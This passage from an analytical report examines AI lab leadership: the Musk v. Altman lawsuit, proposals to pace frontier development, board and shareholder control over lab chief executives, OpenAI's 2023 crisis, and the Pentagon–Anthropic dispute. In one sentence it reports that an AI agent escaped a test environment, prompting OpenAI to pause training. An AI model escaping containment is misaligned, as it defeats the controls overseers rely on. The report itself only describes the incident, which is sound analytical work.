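In October 2022, Musk texted Altman that he was disturbed by OpenAI's $20 billion valuation and called it "a bait and switch". Altman replied that it did feel bad and again offered him shares. Musk started xAI in March 2023, according to a timeline that OpenAI (2024) published while fighting him in court. That month he also signed an open letter calling on all labs to pause training models stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months.

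Musk has presented xAI as a safer alternative to OpenAI and Google. Questioned by his own lawyer, he said AI could end up "killing us all" unless people who wanted to profit from it were denied control. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reports that he later acknowledged xAI is for-profit. xAI began as a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider the public interest, but gave up that status in 2024.

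Musk would probably have started an AI lab for commercial reasons even if he and Altman had stayed friends. ChatGPT had just shown how valuable a language model could be, and people with no grudge against Altman, including Liang Wenfeng, also started labs that year. Musk owned Twitter and its data, and had wanted a large AI effort at Tesla since 2018. His resentment of Altman may have affected when he started xAI, and certainly affected how he talked about the company. Distrust mattered more in the founding of Anthropic, since its founders already had jobs at a leading lab and chose to leave.

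In the earlier example, each lab's leaders have an independent 10% chance of wrongly releasing a dangerous model, so going from three labs to five raises the chance of a release from 27% to 41%. If distrust produced only one of the two extra labs, it accounts for about half of that increase. Anthropic would reply that the example it sets makes other labs more careful, an effect the calculation doesn't include.

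### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, and Microsoft also became a defendant. By the trial in Oakland in April 2026, his main claims were unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, which means using money given to a charity for another purpose. He wanted damages, an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, and Altman's removal from the board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026).

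Musk's lawyer said that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity". Musk testified that he had been open to a small for-profit arm "as long as the tail didn't wag the dog". Musk's strongest evidence was probably Brockman's private journal from 2017, where Brockman wrote that converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI says Musk's side took the line out of context.

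OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury that Musk sued because he "didn't get his way with OpenAI". He said there was no record of a promise that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit forever, and that Musk had cut off quarterly donations of $5 million during the 2017 talks. Axios reports that Savitt implied in cross-examination that Musk worried more about safety whenever someone else was in charge. When Savitt asked what Musk knew about OpenAI's safety protocols, Musk replied that a company seeking profit could not be safe.

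The documents mostly support Savitt's account of Musk's motives. On September 15, 2017, Musk registered a for-profit company called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies to be OpenAI's new structure. That is hard to reconcile with a principled objection to profit, but it is consistent with objecting to a for-profit company that somebody else controlled. Musk's mixed motives do not clear Altman and Brockman, who could still have broken a promise to him.

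On May 18, a nine-person jury deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its advisory verdict (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). The court therefore never decided who had betrayed whom. The jury found that Musk had known about the restructuring plans by 2021 and had missed a three-year deadline, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The emails make this finding look reasonable. In March 2019, Altman sent Musk a draft announcement of the for-profit arm, and Musk's only recorded response was to ask him to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in it.

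Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The jury had answered only questions about the deadline for suing (The Decoder, 2026). The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because when Musk's time to sue ran out was a question of fact, and she thought substantial evidence supported the jury's answer (Fortune, 2026). The emails and testimony are more useful to a forecaster than the verdict, which is not evidence of anyone's motives.

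### Can rivals agree to slow down?

Altman and Amodei have feuded openly. In February 2026 Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI's plan to put ads in ChatGPT, and Altman called them "clearly dishonest". Two weeks later, at a summit in New Delhi, India's prime minister had executives join hands on stage, but Altman and Amodei, who were standing side by side, did not join theirs.

Yet when Amodei published his call to slow AI development in September, Altman said he agreed about the "need to pace the frontier", as the Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate* (2026) reported. Musk was favourable too, four months after losing to Altman in court. Agreeing committed them to little, since Amodei's limits on pace depended on everyone joining in, but they did not reject the idea just because a rival proposed it.

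Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's position in the market. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself, even if Amodei is sincere. A general slowdown might well help whichever company is ahead, which is a reason to want somebody other than Amodei to set the pace. The same reason would apply to Altman if OpenAI were leading.

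In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, meaning its models' loss before any reinforcement learning. He wrote that publishing it gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but that shared safety measures were more urgent, and he linked to Amodei's essay (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). That same week, Amodei accused unnamed rivals of commercial and political positioning.

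On November 30, Amodei and Altman published new proposals within hours of each other. Amodei said Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei also proposed principles for legislation, including placing outside evaluators in labs and setting a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses these principles in turn.

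Altman and Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power, but that superintelligence needs limits. Their limits would cap AI's capabilities relative to people's, and could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin notes that they did not say where to set this limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. OpenAI says it has already paused training and testing of its most capable models once, in September, after an agent escaped a test environment.

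As a yardstick, OpenAI suggested perplexity, which is another way of expressing loss:

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 8 means that a model's uncertainty about the next word is roughly that of a choice among eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would bar any lab from going below a set perplexity until it had shown adequate safeguards.

Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution, published Anthropic's own loss curve and said he was eager to collaborate. He then raised three objections to basing a limit on loss.

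- Loss misses much of what makes a model capable. It covers only pretraining, and labs then use reinforcement learning to teach models to write code or solve science problems. Two models with the same loss can therefore have very different abilities.
- Labs could game it. Loss depends partly on the text a lab uses for the test, for example, so a lab might pick text that made its model look weaker.
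- A limit on loss would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which the limit would not cover.

Kaplan's objections are technical. They would be just as valid if a colleague had proposed the limit, and better measurements could resolve them. Kaplan also shares OpenAI's aim of keeping humans in control, and treats the drawbacks as problems for a complete system of limits to solve. A technical objection can still be convenient for the objector's lab, because any measure will suit some labs better than others, but Kaplan also gave his competitors useful data.

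Personal hostility has not stopped these companies from exchanging data and ideas. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety, even though Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude that same summer. But they have not yet had to accept a binding limit that hurts one of them more than the other. If they fail to agree on one, rivalry may not be the reason, because even companies on good terms would need a reliable way to measure what is being limited, a way to catch cheating, and confidence that competition law allowed the agreement.

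### How distrust changes a decision

An executive who distrusts a rival tends to think the rival's AI would be more dangerous, and also that the rival will break any promise to hold back. The build-or-abstain formula can include both. If k is the chance that the rival keeps its promise, the chance that it builds anyway is 1 − k, and holding back is worth

(1 − k)[B(1 − r) − Lr]

Suppose again that B = 1, L = 10 and the executive puts the risk from her own lab at 20%. Building is then worth −1.2, so she should hold back whenever holding back is worth more than that.

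| Risk if the rival builds (r) | Chance the rival keeps its promise (k) | Value of holding back | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60% | −0.70 | Hold back |
| 35% | 60% | −1.14 | Hold back |
| 25% | 40% | −1.05 | Hold back |
| 35% | 40% | −1.71 | Build |

Neither kind of distrust alone would make her build in this example, but the two together do. The rival is probably making the same calculation about her, and if it learns that she expects to be cheated, it has less reason to keep its word. The example also assumes that no third lab would build, which becomes less plausible with each new company.

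Executives have some grounds for doubting one another's promises. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, got the impression from a conversation with Amodei that Anthropic had committed not to meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. Anthropic never made that a firm public commitment, and in March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it said beat GPT-4 on most common tests. An OpenAI executive who remembers this might reasonably want more than a promise from Amodei.

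Inspection can make a promise credible even if executives' opinions of each other don't improve. If outside checks raised k to 80% in the table's last row, holding back would be worth −0.57, and the executive would hold back while still thinking the rival careless. The outside evaluators that Amodei promised in September could provide such checks. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, they would monitor how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well humans oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. This would give OpenAI some evidence of whether Anthropic was keeping its word, but Anthropic would need similar checks at OpenAI to get the same evidence about its rival.

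## What boards, staff, investors and governments can stop

An executive can act on a belief, such as distrust of a rival, only where she has discretion. A board, staff, investors or a government may try to stop her, and their strongest option is to remove her from her job. Who can do that varies widely between labs.

### Who can dismiss the leader

In an American company, shareholders normally elect the directors, and the directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive. A chief executive who controls most of the votes can therefore replace any director who turns against him. Super-voting shares, which carry extra votes, let a founder do this while owning a small part of the company. If a founder owns a fraction f of the shares, each with m votes, and every other share has one vote, the founder's part of the vote is

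mf / (mf + 1 − f)

If a founder's shares carry m votes each and all other shares carry one, the founder holds a majority of the votes once they own more than 1/(m + 1) of the company. With ten votes a share, as at Meta and SpaceX, that is a little over 9%.

| Company | Chief executive | Who can dismiss him | Can he block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | The board, which a nonprofit foundation appoints | Not with votes |
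| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | The board, most of which a trust elects | Not alone |
| Alphabet | Sundar Pichai | The board, which Larry Page and Sergey Brin can replace if they agree | No |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | The board, which he can replace | Yes |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | Holders of the super-voting shares, nearly all of them his | Yes |

Zuckerberg owned about 13.5% of Meta in 2025. The formula gives him 61% of the votes, about what Meta reported to its shareholders. Page and Brin had a majority at Alphabet that year only if they voted together. Pichai has almost no votes, so he keeps his job as long as they are content with him.

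Musk is harder to remove than any of them. He held 85.1% of SpaceX's votes when it filed to go public in May, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Fortune (2026) gives 79%, but the difference hardly affects his position, because only holders of Class B shares can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director. Musk has 93.6% of those shares, as investingLive (2026) reported from the filing, so he can't be removed without his own vote.

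Altman looks like the easiest of the five to remove. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), examines the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns 26% of the business but appoints all of its directors. The other shareholders can remove up to a third of the directors in a year with two-thirds of their votes, but the foundation can fill the empty seats with whomever it likes. The foundation's own directors choose their successors, and Altman was one of eight when Fried and Reiter wrote. OpenAI's charter forbids directors to consider profit when deciding questions of safety or security. A safety committee at the foundation can halt a model's release even if the model satisfies the company's own risk thresholds.

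Anthropic's arrangement is the most complicated. Amodei owns only about 2% of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), two special shares determine who sits on the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, holds one and elects four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders jointly hold the other, which carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and so decides the remaining three seats.

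Amodei cannot cast the founders' share by himself. If most of the founders can't agree, their votes follow the split among public shareholders, and the share lapses if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The trust's four directors could in principle dismiss him without anyone else's vote. But in April one of the four was his sister Daniela, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists her as the board's chair. If she still holds a trust seat and sides with her brother, the other three need a vote from a founder-elected director, or the trustees have to replace her first.

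The trustees also have less power over what Anthropic builds than over who runs it. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that they have no authority over strategy or daily management. They therefore can't order Amodei to delay a model. The trustees include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, the head of a national security think tank and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. He also reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule them. Before the listing, a supermajority of investors could similarly rewrite the trust without the trustees' consent, but Anthropic never disclosed how large that supermajority had to be.

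### What prospectuses say about losing the leader

A board with the power to dismiss its chief executive may not dare to do so if the company depends on him. Companies have to warn investors about anything that could seriously hurt the business, and some of these warnings name individual executives. Meta told investors in February 2024 that it depended on Zuckerberg, and that he and other managers took part in combat sports, extreme sports and recreational aviation, which carry a risk of death. Tesla has long warned that it is highly dependent on Musk and does not have his full attention. Anthropic's prospectus lists Amodei's reputation among its risks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

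Lawyers write these passages to protect the company from lawsuits, and almost any company with a famous founder has one, so they are poor evidence that a different leader would make different decisions. They do suggest that dismissing the leader would be difficult, since directors who have told shareholders that the company needs him would have to explain why they dismissed him.

### OpenAI in November 2023

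OpenAI's board had about as much legal power as a board can have when it dismissed Altman in 2023, but he returned five days later. The nonprofit's six directors fully controlled the business and owed its investors nothing. OpenAI had advised those investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Four directors voted Altman out: chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley of the research organisation RAND, and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, the chair.

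OpenAI's board said publicly only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Sutskever gave a fuller account in an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit. He had been considering removing Altman for at least a year. In the autumn of 2023 he sent Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo a 52-page memo, which he began by accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting his executives against one another. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever admitted that he had relied on secondhand knowledge.

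Toner made further complaints in a 2024 podcast interview. She said that the board learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and that Altman had not told directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund and had misinformed them about the company's safety processes. She also said he had tried to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's.

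People disagree about how far the four directors acted out of fear of AI. Fried and Reiter, who rely on press reports, think safety was at least part of the reason. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's next board, concluded in March 2024 that it was caused by a breakdown in trust, not by worries about safety or the pace of development. That conclusion suited the new board, but Sutskever's testimony mostly supports it. The two explanations also overlap, because directors can't oversee safety if they can't believe what the chief executive tells them about it.

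The crisis then unfolded as follows, in Fried and Reiter's reconstruction:

- On Friday, November 17, at about noon, the directors told Altman on a video call that he was out. Microsoft, which owned 49% of the business, had learned of it only minutes earlier. The board made Murati interim chief executive, and Brockman resigned in protest.
- Over the weekend, Microsoft, the investment firm Thrive Capital and OpenAI's senior managers all pressed for Altman's return. At one point Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One of them replied that its destruction could be consistent with the board's mission.
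- On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman, together with colleagues, to lead a new AI research team.
- On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Murati signed it. So did Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal.
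- On Wednesday the board gave in. Altman became chief executive again, every director except D'Angelo agreed to leave, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman rejoined the board the following March.

The directors could choose the chief executive, but they couldn't make anyone work for that person. Most of OpenAI's value was in its staff's skills. Microsoft already had a licence to the company's technology and supplied its computers, so the staff could have resumed much of the same work at Microsoft. Employees also had money at stake, since Thrive was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

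Even an employee who agreed with the board had good reason to sign the letter, because if most of her colleagues left, her shares would be nearly worthless and her project would be over. The 700 signatures are therefore better evidence of what people at OpenAI expected one another to do than of how many trusted Altman. The board added to the pressure to sign by explaining so little. Sutskever testified that he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

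Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors endangered the investors and set back their own cause. Altman stayed and most of the directors left. Murati and Sutskever later left, and each started a new competing lab.

The chance that a board removes a leader is the chance that it votes to do so times the chance that the dismissal holds. If directors would vote to dismiss a reckless chief executive 40% of the time, and half of those dismissals would survive the reaction, the chief executive has a 20% chance of losing the job. At SpaceX, the chance of such a vote is practically zero. OpenAI's board did vote to dismiss its chief executive in 2023, but the dismissal did not hold.

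The first number is probably lower at OpenAI now, and the second is probably no higher. Fried and Reiter doubt that the present directors will act as their predecessors did, at least in the short run. OpenAI presumably picked them because they seemed unlikely to do so. Its competitors have also caught up, so the world would gain less from holding OpenAI back, and engineers could still take an abandoned project elsewhere.

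### Investors and suppliers

Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board in 2023 and still got the outcome it wanted. Investors with no votes can also withhold money. In 2024 the Japanese firm SoftBank made new funding conditional on OpenAI removing its cap on investors' profits. That December OpenAI announced a plan to remove the cap and end the nonprofit's control of the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise the nonprofit, objected to the loss of control. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped that part of the plan but still removed the cap. The two officials had stopped Altman from making a change he had publicly announced, which OpenAI's directors have not done since 2023.

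Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, in shares with no vote on ordinary matters, according to Zinner. Their influence comes from contracts. Several of Anthropic's suppliers also finance it, on terms that determine when it can draw money and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner found no evidence that any supplier has used these terms to pressure the company.

Cash reserves give a leader some freedom from such pressure. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its November share sales. It owes $70.7 billion under its contracts for the twelve months from the end of September, mostly for computing, so it could pay those bills at that rate for more than a year and a half even if it sold nothing. It can easily afford a six-week delay like the one Amodei announced in November. A pause of several years would be much harder to afford, because Anthropic's commitments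 total roughly $900 billion and it can meet them only if its revenue keeps growing.

### Staff who object

The 2023 letter showed how much power a lab's staff can have when nearly all of them want the same thing. They used it to restore the chief executive. Staff who want to restrain a chief executive are usually a minority, and their simplest option is to leave.

Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of OpenAI's superalignment team in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. It disbanded the team after Leike and his co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, left, and Leike continued his work at Anthropic. Outsiders learned much about OpenAI from his resignation, but the company lost one of the people best placed to object to its next decision.

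Until that month, many people who left OpenAI could not speak as freely as Leike did. The company asked them to sign a promise never to criticise it, and under its exit documents they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. Vox reported these terms, Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former employees from the promise. Publicity worked here because the policy was embarrassing and OpenAI gave up little by dropping it.

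Employees have stopped a valuable project at least once. In 2018 about 4,000 people at Google signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons. It withdrew that promise in February 2025, and employees did not protest on the same scale. By then Google had dismissed dozens of workers who protested against another government contract, and technology companies were cutting jobs.

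OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 may affect how willing others are to object. The Associated Press covered it in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI accused Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

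Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing honest safety work, and a company can enforce a rule more strictly against people who annoy it. To judge the case, outsiders would need to know what the three shared with METR and how OpenAI had treated similar lapses by other staff. Meanwhile, their colleagues must decide what to tell an evaluator without knowing which account is right, and the safe choice is now to say less. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the case had already discouraged open disagreement. If they are right, OpenAI has also weakened the outside checks on its work, because evaluators depend on insiders to tell them what is worth testing.

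### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments can stop things that no board or employee can. In the clearest case so far, a company's leader wanted more restrictions on AI than the government did. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Pentagon later demanded that Anthropic let the armed forces use Claude for any lawful purpose. Amodei refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

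In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on American systems. Anthropic sued. In August a federal court in California largely sided with it, ruling that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its speech. In September a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

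The two rulings conflict less directly than they seem to. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the courts were considering parallel designations under different laws. The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That reasoning could apply to other labs, because every lab influences its models through training. A lab that could not do so would be unable to correct a dangerous model. As of mid-November, the appeals ruling stood.

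Other leaders in much the same position did not refuse. Musk's xAI accepted use for any lawful purpose on classified systems, according to press reports that February. OpenAI reached its own agreement within hours of Trump's order. Altman said it contained the same two prohibitions, but it allowed all lawful purposes and relied on existing law and policy to define the limits. After an outcry, OpenAI renegotiated the wording on surveillance, and Altman conceded the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

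These comparisons don't show what Anthropic would have done under another chief executive. Amodei's replacement would probably have been another co-founder or a senior colleague. The company had already written limits on surveillance and weapons into its terms of use, and its staff had joined partly because of such limits, so that person would probably have refused the first request too. Whether they would have kept refusing once the government threatened the whole business is less certain. An outsider from an ordinary software company would very likely have settled. Who runs the company therefore probably does matter, but considerably less than the gap between Amodei and Musk suggests.

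Nobody at Anthropic stopped Amodei, and at first his refusal seemed to put little money at risk. The contract was worth at most $200 million, and the company raised $30 billion from investors that month. The designation made the refusal much more expensive. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled, and could lead customers to delay purchases. The refusal probably changed little about what the armed forces can do with AI, because they could turn to Anthropic's rivals. It may have improved the terms on which they got the technology, since Altman was negotiating while those two uses were under public scrutiny.

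### Decisions that one person still makes

Directors, employees and judges can stop a decision only if they hear about it in time. They can usually do so with a stock-market listing or a change of legal structure, because each takes months and needs many signatures. But a chief executive can decide in an afternoon to shorten a test from six weeks to two, and the only people who know may be those running it.

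The choices that matter most for loss of control are often of this second kind. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, but the company may use a model internally without ever releasing it. At Anthropic, Amodei and his managers divide computing power among customers, safety research and the next model, and the trustees have no say. Anthropic warned investors that it could lose sight of parts of its own operations as Claude does more of its engineering. If that happens, even Amodei will make some of these decisions without knowing it.

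The checks have also mostly worked against restraint. OpenAI's staff and investors reversed a dismissal meant to restrain Altman, SoftBank got the profit cap removed, and the Pentagon punished a company for limiting what its model could do. The two attorneys general and Google's petitioners are the main exceptions. A leader who wants to move faster therefore has more discretion than one who wants to slow down. Altman says he would defy his investors to stop a dangerous project, but his own staff might prevent him from doing so.

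Nobody can dismiss Musk or Zuckerberg, however, for being too cautious or too hasty. Either could halt his company's most advanced training for a year and keep his job, though his best researchers might leave. Zuckerberg could also publish the weights of Meta's most capable model, and no director or shareholder could overrule him.

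## How much depends on the person and how much on circumstances

A leader with a lot of discretion may still do what anyone else in the job would have done. Zuckerberg could publish the weights of Meta's best model, but if every plausible head of Meta would make the same decision about them, it hardly matters that he is the one deciding. Economists and political scientists have tried for decades to separate the effects of leaders from those of their circumstances, mostly by studying what happens when a leader leaves. AI labs are too few and too young for such a study, so a forecaster has to start with results from ordinary companies and countries and judge how well they apply to AI labs.

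### Managers who change companies

Companies choose their leaders, which makes the influence of those leaders hard to measure. A cautious company tends to hire cautious leaders, so its caution may have little to do with whoever runs it. In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) dealt with part of this problem by following managers from one company to another. If a manager's old company borrowed heavily while she was there, and her new one starts to borrow heavily after she arrives, her preferences may be the reason.

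Bertrand and Schoar studied about 600 large American companies between 1969 and 1999, and slightly over 500 top managers who had spent at least three years at each of two companies. Only 117 of these managers moved from one chief executive job to another. For each kind of decision, the researchers calculated how much of the variation they could explain by the company, the year and measures such as size, and then how much more they could explain by adding the managers' identities.

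Accounting for managers, as well as company and year, raised the share of variation explained by a little over four percentage points on average. The increase was 2 points for how much debt a company carried, about 5 for research budgets and 11 for the number of acquisitions. It was also about 5 points for capital spending, where company and year already explained 91% of the variation, so managers accounted for more than half of what was left.

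Individual managers differed more than a reader might guess from these percentages. The average company made 0.7 acquisitions a year. A manager at the 75th percentile raised that by 0.44, and one at the 25th percentile lowered it by 0.49. Like the decisions that matter most at an AI lab, such as whether to publish a model's weights, acquisitions are large, infrequent, and made by a few people at the top.

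Bertrand and Schoar also reran their analysis as if each manager had joined the second company three years earlier. The pattern almost vanished, so the companies seem to have changed only after the managers arrived. But Bertrand and Schoar did not claim to have measured what managers cause, because boards do not choose executives at random. A board that has already decided to buy competitors will look for someone who is good at it. In *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk* (2020), Schoar, Yeung and Zuo used the same approach and found that managers help explain how exposed a company is to swings in the whole market, but their result has the same weakness.

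### Deaths, luck and hospital stays

Researchers can separate a leader's influence from the board's choice by studying leaders who leave for reasons unrelated to the company, such as a sudden death. If chief executives have strong personal styles, unusually large changes in policy should follow these departures. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, found no such pattern in a large set of American companies. They did find unusually large changes after departures related to the company's situation, and these changes were larger when the board probably had more candidates to choose from. Boards seem to pick a new kind of leader when they want a new policy.

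*Managers with and without Style* reports that managers don't appear to take their styles with them to a new employer. It also concludes that the standard statistical test for manager effects, which Bertrand and Schoar used, is unsuitable. One difficulty with any such test is that company policies drift slowly, so five years under one manager will look different from the next five even if neither manager did anything distinctive.

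Google's situation also influenced its decision to replace Hassabis with Kavukcuoglu. If Google DeepMind now releases models faster, that may be because Google already wanted faster releases and chose Kavukcuoglu for that reason, rather than because of something he brought to the job.

The effects of luck can also be mistaken for the effects of leadership. Suppose a company's profits are pure chance, and it has three chief executives in fifteen years, each for five. Average profits will still be higher under some than under others. In a large sample of such companies, the identity of the chief executive will appear to explain about 1/5 of the variation in yearly profits, and the identity of the company about 1/15. A careless researcher would attribute the difference, about 13% of the variation, to chief executives, even though they had no effect.

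Markus Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, argued that much of what earlier studies had measured was luck of this sort. Timothy Quigley and Scott Graffin replied in 2017 that a better method still finds an effect well above chance, but Fitza was not persuaded. Bertrand and Schoar's figures include a penalty for adding so many managers to the calculation, which corrects for luck that changes every year but not for luck that lasts.

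*Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) holds the company and its leader constant by using Danish records to study how companies performed while their chief executives were in hospital. Profits and investment fell, and illness among other senior managers did not have the same effect. The effect was larger in growing companies, in industries that depend on skilled staff and under younger chief executives, conditions that describe most AI labs fairly well.

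However, a company whose chief executive is in hospital has nobody in charge for a while, rather than someone different. The Danish study therefore shows that companies need a chief executive, but it can't show how much depends on who that is.

One theory gives a reason to expect larger effects at AI labs. Dessein and Santos argue in *Managerial Style and Attention* that in complex environments, managers spend their limited attention in ways that amplify small differences in expertise, so similar companies can end up behaving very differently. In simpler environments, attention evens out those differences. DeepMind's years on reinforcement learning while OpenAI built language models would fit this theory, but one famous case is weak evidence for it.

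### Heads of government

Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied 57 national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents after the Second World War. They compared economic growth before and after each death and found that it changed by more than chance would explain. A leader one standard deviation better than another added about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, which makes an economy about 16% larger after a decade.

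Nearly all of the effect came from autocracies, and it was strongest in those without political parties or a legislature. Jones and Olken could not detect an effect in democracies. This may also explain why Fee and colleagues found so little effect after deaths at American companies, most of which have boards and shareholders who can object. Among the labs, SpaceX and Meta are most like the autocracies, since Musk and Zuckerberg can't be removed without their consent.

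Robert Jervis (2013), in *Do Leaders Matter and How Would We Know?*, stressed that judging how much a leader matters depends on who else could have held the office. To judge how much George W. Bush mattered to the invasion of Iraq, we could compare him with Al Gore, who nearly won the 2000 election, or with Dick Cheney, who would have taken over if Bush had died. Bush looks far more important in the comparison with Gore.

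A similar problem arose in November 2023, when OpenAI's board appointed two interim chief executives in three days. Mira Murati wanted Altman back and would probably have continued much as before. Emmett Shear had said that September that AI progress should slow to a tenth or a fifth of its current speed. Altman's executive effect was therefore small or large, depending on which of them would have stayed. Most of the staff were threatening to leave, so Shear might have had little work left to slow down.

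Jacques Hymans came closest to measuring what leaders believe. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), he asked why so few of the countries that could build nuclear weapons have done so. He analysed speeches by leaders in France, Australia, Argentina and India to gauge how they saw their own nation and its main rival. In his account, the leaders who sought the bomb combined fear of the rival with great confidence in their own country, and few leaders have both.

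Australia is one of his better cases. John Gorton, prime minister from 1968, was reluctant to accept the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and backed a reactor that could have supplied plutonium for weapons. After he lost office in 1971, his successor shelved the reactor, and Gough Whitlam's government ratified the treaty in 1973. Australia's scientists and neighbours had hardly changed in that time.

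Fear of a rival combined with confidence in oneself also produces the saviour premium in Tan's model of AI races. But people who found AI labs do so because they want to build AI, whereas countries don't usually choose prime ministers for wanting a nuclear bomb. Lab leaders' beliefs therefore probably vary less than those of the politicians Hymans studied. Hymans also looked at only a handful of countries and relied on public speeches, which have some of the same problems as an executive's interviews when used as evidence of beliefs.

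### What the labs do alike

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, fears AI, but his company, like OpenAI, has committed to spending enormous sums on the hardware that makes AI stronger. The two companies compete for the same chips and researchers, and each releases a new model soon after the other does.

Their leaders also use similar rhetoric. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) finds the same four rhetorical moves in Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, essays published within weeks of each other in the autumn of 2024. They share these moves even though Altman's essay is about a thousand words long and expresses few doubts, while Amodei's is ten times as long and full of qualifications.

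- The author distances himself from hype and then produces a good deal of it. Amodei complains about AI leaders who talk like prophets, and goes on to predict a doubling of the human lifespan.
- AI appears as the next stage of history instead of the result of decisions by companies and investors. Altman reduces decades of disputed research to the words "deep learning worked".
- The author admits that there are risks, but the admission does not make his promises any smaller.
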